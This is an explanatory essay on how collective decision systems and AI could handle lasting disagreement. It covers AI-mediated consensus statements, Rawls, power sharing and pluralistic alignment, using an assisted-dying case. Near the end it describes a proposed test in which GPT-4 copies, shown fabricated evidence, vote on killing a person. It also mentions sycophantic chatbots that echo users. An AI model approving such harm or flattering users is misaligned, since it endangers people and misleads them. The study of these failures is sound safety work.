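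Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose the best drafts. The members then ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to write new drafts. After a second vote, the members chose between the old winner and the new one. Each question took about 15 minutes, and the members never spoke to one another.

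The design avoids some of the problems of a single reward score. It predicts a separate ranking for each person and combines the rankings by a rule the designers chose so that near-identical drafts don't split the vote.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who had some training and could earn a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, though professional mediators might have done better than these participants did. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but not detectably fairer as summaries.

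Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points. In the first set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Divisions didn't shrink in groups where people only read and rated one another's opinions. However, the AI may not have caused the change, because views also converged when the human mediator's statement won.

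Minorities kept some influence over the text. They made up 29% of members on average, and their weight in the statements rose from 0.29 at first to 0.36 after the criticisms. But when people changed their views, they moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on something false.

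### Criticisms and alternatives

Some critics object to the machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several papers from 2025. In one, Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be steered towards consensus. In another, Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that such technical fixes take the politics out of public questions.

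Others regret the loss of human contact. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure a very controlled form of deliberation, and *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, says AI should support the human relationships that democracy depends on. But privacy also has advantages, since people may admit things to a machine that they wouldn't tell a neighbour.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, accept that people who never meet may not build the trust they need to carry out a policy together. They also worry that the system may predict rankings less accurately for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English, and that their votes would then count for less. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

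A statement that has to please thousands of people might also have almost no content. The 2026 paper suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statements at every stage, but a view held by one person at each table might be lost in the first.

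Generative social choice produces a set of statements instead of a single one. *Habermolt* (2026) explains that Fish and colleagues developed methods for choosing a set that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. If five statements are chosen to represent 100 people, for example, a view that 20 of them share should get roughly one. This gives a fairer picture of a divided public than a single statement would, but someone else still has to make the decision.

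*Habermolt* also notes that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator is, so it proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but a person whose representative did all the listening would have less reason to change their mind.

### Does a shared statement settle the conflict?

Five people who disagree about the voting age could all sincerely endorse a statement that young people deserve a say in their future, but that the group is divided on whether 16-year-olds are mature enough to vote. Parliament must still choose an age, and some of the five will dislike its choice. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues recognise this, and say that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of "settled disagreement".

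People's views changed, but only slightly. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises the agreement score by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one such move in every five groups. The researchers measured views immediately before and after the sessions, so the changes may not have lasted.

Nobody in the experiments had to give anything up, either. The two villages could both endorse a statement that everyone deserves a fair share of the river and still fight over the last unit of water. A mediator can do more when people have misjudged one another, like the Saudi men who wrongly thought other men opposed women working. In such cases, a statement everyone endorses can show people that they already agreed.

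If the statements decided real policies, people would also have a reason to game the process. The minority's weight rose after the round of criticism, so a minority member who liked the first draft might criticise it anyway, hoping to move the next one closer to their view.

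## If some conflicts remain, what should a collective decision system aim for?

Some people will still lose after bargaining, payments and discussion. Since a collective decision system can't satisfy everyone, it needs another aim. Philosophers and designers have proposed several, which differ in how much people must agree on and in what the losers get.

Assisted dying is a hard test for all of them. Suppose Nora is terminally ill and wants a doctor to help her die at home. Otto lives at the other end of the country and will never hear of her, but he believes such deaths are murder and wants the state to prevent them. Keeping Nora's death out of his sight won't satisfy him, because he objects to it happening at all.

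### A shared idea of justice, or a truce?

Rawls expected disagreements like this one to last. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argued that a state could keep everyone to a single religious or moral doctrine only by oppression. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he explained that even reasonable people stay divided because the evidence on hard questions is complicated, moral concepts are vague in borderline cases, and people with different life experiences weigh the same considerations differently.

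Rawls hoped that such people could still accept the same principles of justice for their political institutions, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because God wants faith to be free, and an atheist because nobody should have to attend a ceremony they don't believe in. Rawls also thought that citizens arguing about fundamental political questions should give reasons that people of other creeds could accept, an ideal he called public reason. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes it as an ideal for equal citizens who hold power over one another without sharing a doctrine. People who lose a vote keep their basic rights and get a justification in terms they can recognise.

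Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it benefits. Two faiths might tolerate each other while they are evenly matched, but if one grew much stronger, it would have a reason to end the truce, like the country that expected to gain power over its rival. In an overlapping consensus, the stronger faith would still tolerate the other because its members think toleration is right.

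Rawls admitted that such a consensus is sometimes impossible until firmly held beliefs change, though he thought a truce could grow into one as people got used to living under it. The English philosopher John Gray preferred to settle for the truce. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argued from value pluralism that reasonable people disagree about justice as deeply as about the good life, so principles of justice can't unite them. But they do share an interest in living together peacefully, and they can build institutions around that. Gray still thought no regime that practises genocide or torture is legitimate, however stable.

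A truce requires less agreement, so it is possible in more places, but a weak minority may get very little from it. Rawls offers losers more, but people who share his principles can still disagree about what follows from them. Rawls and five other philosophers told the US Supreme Court that the constitution protects a dying patient's choice to end her life with a doctor's help. In 1997 all nine justices rejected that claim. Gray's approach might produce a compromise that permits assisted dying only in the last months of life. Otto might put up with that while he is outnumbered, but he would still regard each permitted death as murder.

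### A fair hearing and an open argument

In *Justice Is Conflict*, Hampshire (1996) gave up on agreement about what is just. He argued that neither a city nor a person's mind is ever harmonious, contrary to Plato, who had described justice as harmony in both. His example was one of Plato's stories, in which Leontius passes the corpses of some executed people and longs to look at them, is disgusted with himself, covers his face and finally runs over to stare.

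On this view, most societies share a practice of weighing opposing arguments in courts, councils and inquiries. The details vary, but a procedure that refuses to hear one side is unjust everywhere. Even a duel has rules that give both men an equal chance. Hampshire thought this was why people have always felt that Pushkin's death in a duel was different from Marlowe's in a pub brawl.

The losers get a hearing, and they can see that the winners had to answer them. But the rule doesn't settle who counts as a side. Athenian courts gave both parties equal time to speak, yet women and slaves could not plead before them. The rule also doesn't settle what to do once everyone has spoken. A parliament could listen to Otto for a week and then vote for Nora's position, and he might still object that hearing him out doesn't make murder acceptable.

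The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe wants such arguments to stay open. As *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) explains, Mouffe thinks every consensus excludes somebody and that conflict will always be part of politics. She wants democracy to turn enemies into adversaries, who accept each other as legitimate and share democratic principles but disagree about what those principles mean. On her view, if parliament permits assisted dying, the question stays open and Otto can keep campaigning against it.

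This approach treats losers with respect, but it leaves Nora with a right that the next parliament could take away. It also depends on more agreement than it first appears to, because adversaries must already accept democracy and one another's place in it, which is close to what Rawls wanted. It fails when one side thinks the other has no right to compete for power.

Some AI researchers have reached similar conclusions. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a chatbot should keep real value conflicts visible and not just echo its user's views. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) prefers what political theorists call meta-consensus, in which people still disagree about what to do but understand why they disagree. Otto and Nora could plausibly reach meta-consensus, and it might make them less hostile, but the state would still have to permit or forbid her death.

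### A floor of rights with local rules above it

A state can guarantee some basic rights everywhere, so that people who lose a political conflict are safe from the worst treatment. It can let its regions set their own laws on other questions.

The European Court of Human Rights does something like this for whole countries. In 2002 it ruled against Diane Pretty, a British woman with motor neurone disease who wanted her husband to be allowed to help her die. The judges held that the right to life does not include a right to die, and they let the British ban stand. In 2022 the court considered the case of a Belgian woman with long-standing depression. A doctor had ended her life at her request, and her son learned of it the next day. The court found that her death had not violated her right to life but Belgium had reviewed it badly, partly because the same doctor sat on the board that checked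 such cases.

So one country may permit assisted dying and another may forbid it, but only because the judges left the question out of the floor of rights. Otto thinks the right to life forbids assisted dying everywhere, and Nora thinks her right to control her own body protects it everywhere. People who disagree this deeply will also disagree about which rights belong in the floor.

Local rules have a further weakness when people care about what happens elsewhere. Suppose a country of 100 people has two regions.

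| Region | Want assisted dying permitted | Want it forbidden | Local law |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 45 | 5 | Permitted |
| South | 15 | 35 | Forbidden |

A national law permitting assisted dying would go against the wishes of 40 people. With local laws, only 20 people live under a rule they oppose. But if the 35 opponents in the South are like Otto, they also object to deaths in the North, so 55 people are unhappy with the arrangement. The opponents may still prefer local laws to national permission, because there will be fewer assisted deaths, but they have no reason to stop campaigning for a national ban.

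People who dislike their local law can move. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described how people might choose towns by the public services they offered. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, apply this model to online communities that each run their own chatbot. They point out that it assumes moving is easy, which is often untrue for people with close ties to a community. Moving is even harder for someone as ill as Nora. A community can also make leaving harder, for example by controlling its members' money, so a system that relies on exit needs a central power to protect people's ability to leave. Moving wouldn't help Otto either, because people elsewhere would still be dying in a way he thinks is wrong.

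### Taking turns and sharing power

Rivals can also take turns. After an inconclusive election in 1984, Shimon Peres and Yitzhak Shamir agreed to serve as Israel's prime minister for about two years each. Rotation works well when each turn is worth about the same and the loser can wait without serious harm. Alternating the law on assisted dying would suit neither side, because Nora might fall ill in a year when it was banned, and Otto could not undo the deaths from a year when it was allowed.

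In the late 1960s the political scientist Arend Lijphart described how some divided countries stay peaceful by sharing power. The leaders of all the main groups govern together and divide public posts in proportion to each group's size. Each group runs some of its own affairs, such as schools, and can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests. Power sharing depends more on agreement among leaders than among their followers, and no large group loses completely.

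Fixed shares of power can become outdated. Under a 1943 pact, Lebanon's president is a Maronite Christian, its prime minister a Sunni Muslim and its speaker a Shia Muslim. Christians also had six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims. That ratio lasted until the end of the civil war that began in 1975, although Muslims had probably become the majority well before then.

Vetoes also protect only the groups that have them. In 2015 a narrow majority of Northern Ireland's assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party blocked it with a veto that existed to protect unionists and nationalists from each other. Gay people in both communities had no such veto. They could marry there only after the British parliament legalised same-sex marriage in 2019, while the assembly was suspended. A similar veto over assisted dying would preserve whichever law was already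 in force.

### A separate world for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a way to avoid almost all collective decisions. A very advanced AI system could give each person a simulated world designed around their own values. The system would never have to combine people's preferences, so Arrow's theorem would not apply. Two heirs who wanted the same house could each have a perfect copy. A sadist could satisfy his desires by tormenting simulated characters who felt nothing, without hurting anyone.

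Separate worlds would end many quarrels over land and goods, but not those in which one person's goal involves other people. Otto's world could be free of assisted dying, but Nora's would not be. If the system made him forget that her world exists, he would falsely believe that his wish had come true. A chess player who wants to beat her real rivals has the same problem, as does a father who wants to live with a son who would rather live elsewhere.

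The inhabitants would also need some common rules. If the simulated characters were realistic enough to feel pain, the sadist would have real victims, and somebody outside his world would have to decide what he could do to them. The worlds would all run on the same limited supply of computers and energy, so a person who wanted an ever larger world would still be competing with everyone else. Whoever controlled the machines would have power over all the inhabitants.

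### AI systems that fit their setting

Proposals for AI in the world people already share have to deal with the same disagreements. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people would agree about ethics given enough time and information. They find this assumption in the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Leibo and colleagues would rather treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it.

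They propose building AI systems that behave appropriately, meaning in ways that people in a given setting approve of. A mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant. A chatbot that has to suit every setting at once sounds like a corporate helpline. They would therefore give AI systems more information about their setting and let each community shape the rules of the systems it uses. The systems would keep learning as norms changed, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them. A company could supply a general model with basic safeguards, and communities would adapt their own copies. For example, a Catholic hospice and a Swiss right-to-die society could have chatbots that discussed Nora's choices differently.

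On this view, people need to share institutions such as courts and legislatures, but not values. The 2024 paper by Leibo and colleagues adds that a society must keep people engaged when its decisions go against them. The 2025 paper is less demanding. It allows that a society can be stable because the losers think a decision is legitimate, because they fear the police, or because they are used to the rules, although these situations are very different for the losers themselves.

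Norms can also entrench the powerful. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that a society's norms may involve exclusion or domination, and that designers should not treat a description of a norm as an endorsement of it. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that slaveholding societies considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research finding that women are asked to do thankless tasks more often than men, and agree more often. A system that learns from people's approval and disapproval will learn most from those who feel free to express them.

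Leibo and colleagues want to divide power among many communities so that none can dominate the rest. This would protect communities from one another, but it wouldn't protect a weak member from her own community. They deny that their view is relativist, because researchers can study rigorously how well different institutions manage conflict. But a rigid caste system may also manage conflict well. They also want societies to flourish, but people disagree about what flourishing means.

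They admit that they haven't solved two cases. The first is that an extremist network might adapt a chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and they think whether the company behind the original model should stop it will depend on the circumstances. The second is the hard problem of toleration, which is how to get a large group to put up with a smaller one it finds unacceptable. They say that letting people personalise their AI doesn't solve this problem, which is the one Otto has with people like Nora.

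*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also proposes many AI systems with different standards, but says that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate the standards for its role. This protects weak people better than inherited norms do, provided they get a place in the negotiations. Somebody must still decide who has a stake, such as whether Otto has one in the advice Nora's chatbot gives her.

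### Richer accounts of what people value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning AI systems one at a time isn't enough, because the institutions around them distort what people want. For example, a person's wish for friendship becomes a social network's count of daily users, then an advertiser's count of views and finally a quarterly revenue figure. They therefore want to align AI systems and institutions together with what people value.

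Edelman and colleagues blame part of the problem on how designers record people's values. A list of preferences shows what people chose but not why, so designers can't use it to tell addiction from enjoyment. Written principles such as "be helpful" are too vague. Helping a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam could mean giving the answers or making the student work them out. They propose "thick" models of value, which also record people's reasons and how their values are related. The models would limit what counts as a value, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says.

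In the main example, Americans considered how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in such a choice. Some who had first wanted ChatGPT to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion later talked about giving her a chance to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and an algorithm used these judgments to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

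Edelman and colleagues would use similar methods to change institutions. For example, an intermediary could bargain with an AI company on behalf of thousands of users and pay it according to how much it improved their lives by their own standards. This would give the company a reason to care about more than how long people use its product.

But thick values may hide disagreement. The participants were choosing how a chatbot should talk to a girl, not whether abortion should be legal. Nora and Otto could both value compassion for the dying and still want opposite laws. The method also deliberately filters out ideological slogans, although Edelman and colleagues recognise that a slogan can be shorthand for a considered position. If the interviewer treats Otto's opposition to killing as a slogan, it will be filtered out before anyone compares his values with Nora's. The 89% figure is good evidence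 that people can agree on how to give advice, but little evidence of whether they would accept a law in the same spirit. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

### A parliament of moral views

Dale and Saad (2024) begin *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* by questioning whether people's values deserve to be followed at all. Suppose a woman learns that her belief about where baobab trees grow came from a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill, because it favoured values that helped people's ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

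Some philosophers use this argument against all moral beliefs, and others only against particular ones, such as the belief that people may put themselves or their own species first. If the narrower arguments succeed, they weaken the moral case for some of the partiality that sets people against one another, but they wouldn't remove it, since a parent who accepted the argument would still love her own child most. The narrower arguments are also hard to limit, because the same reasoning could count against valuing friends and family at all. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial, and some critics reply that the arguments would discredit too many other beliefs.

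Dale and Saad mainly worry that a bad debunking argument could lead a powerful AI system to abandon good values. They think changing values too slowly is safer than changing them too fast, since people can correct a delay later but may not survive a catastrophe. So they propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed.

In their simplest example, the members are three copies of GPT-4. One is a utilitarian, one thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and one follows common-sense morality. The researchers would show them fabricated evidence that humans believe early death is bad merely because of an accident of evolution. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. A single vote against would block the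 proposal.

Suppose each member has a 10% chance of approving a terrible act and a 90% chance of approving a good one, and that all of them must agree.

| Members | Chance that a terrible act passes | Chance that a good act passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 73% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 12% |

Adding members makes the parliament much safer, but a large parliament rarely acts. The figures also depend on members making their mistakes independently. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so three could be little safer than one. Dale and Saad add that the approach suits only situations where waiting is safe, which rules out driving on a motorway.

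The parliament was designed to prevent disastrous mistakes, not to share power fairly among people who disagree. If its members split over assisted dying, the parliament would do nothing, so Nora would lose where the law already forbids the practice and Otto would lose where the law permits it.

Someone would also have to assign the seats before such a parliament could settle disputes like theirs. Dale and Saad leave its size and membership adjustable, so under majority rule a designer could decide most votes in advance by giving utilitarians two of the three seats. Even if each view received seats in proportion to its supporters, which sounds fairer, someone would have to decide whether Catholics and Muslims who oppose assisted dying hold one view or two. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) warns that a system can collect many preferences and still impose one way of seeing the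 world. For example, a parliament with a seat for every policy on the use of river water might not represent the Māori of New Zealand's Whanganui River, who regard the river as an ancestor.

If every decision had to be unanimous, the number of seats each view held would matter much less, but the choice of which views to admit would matter more. Supporters of an excluded view would lack the veto that everyone else had.
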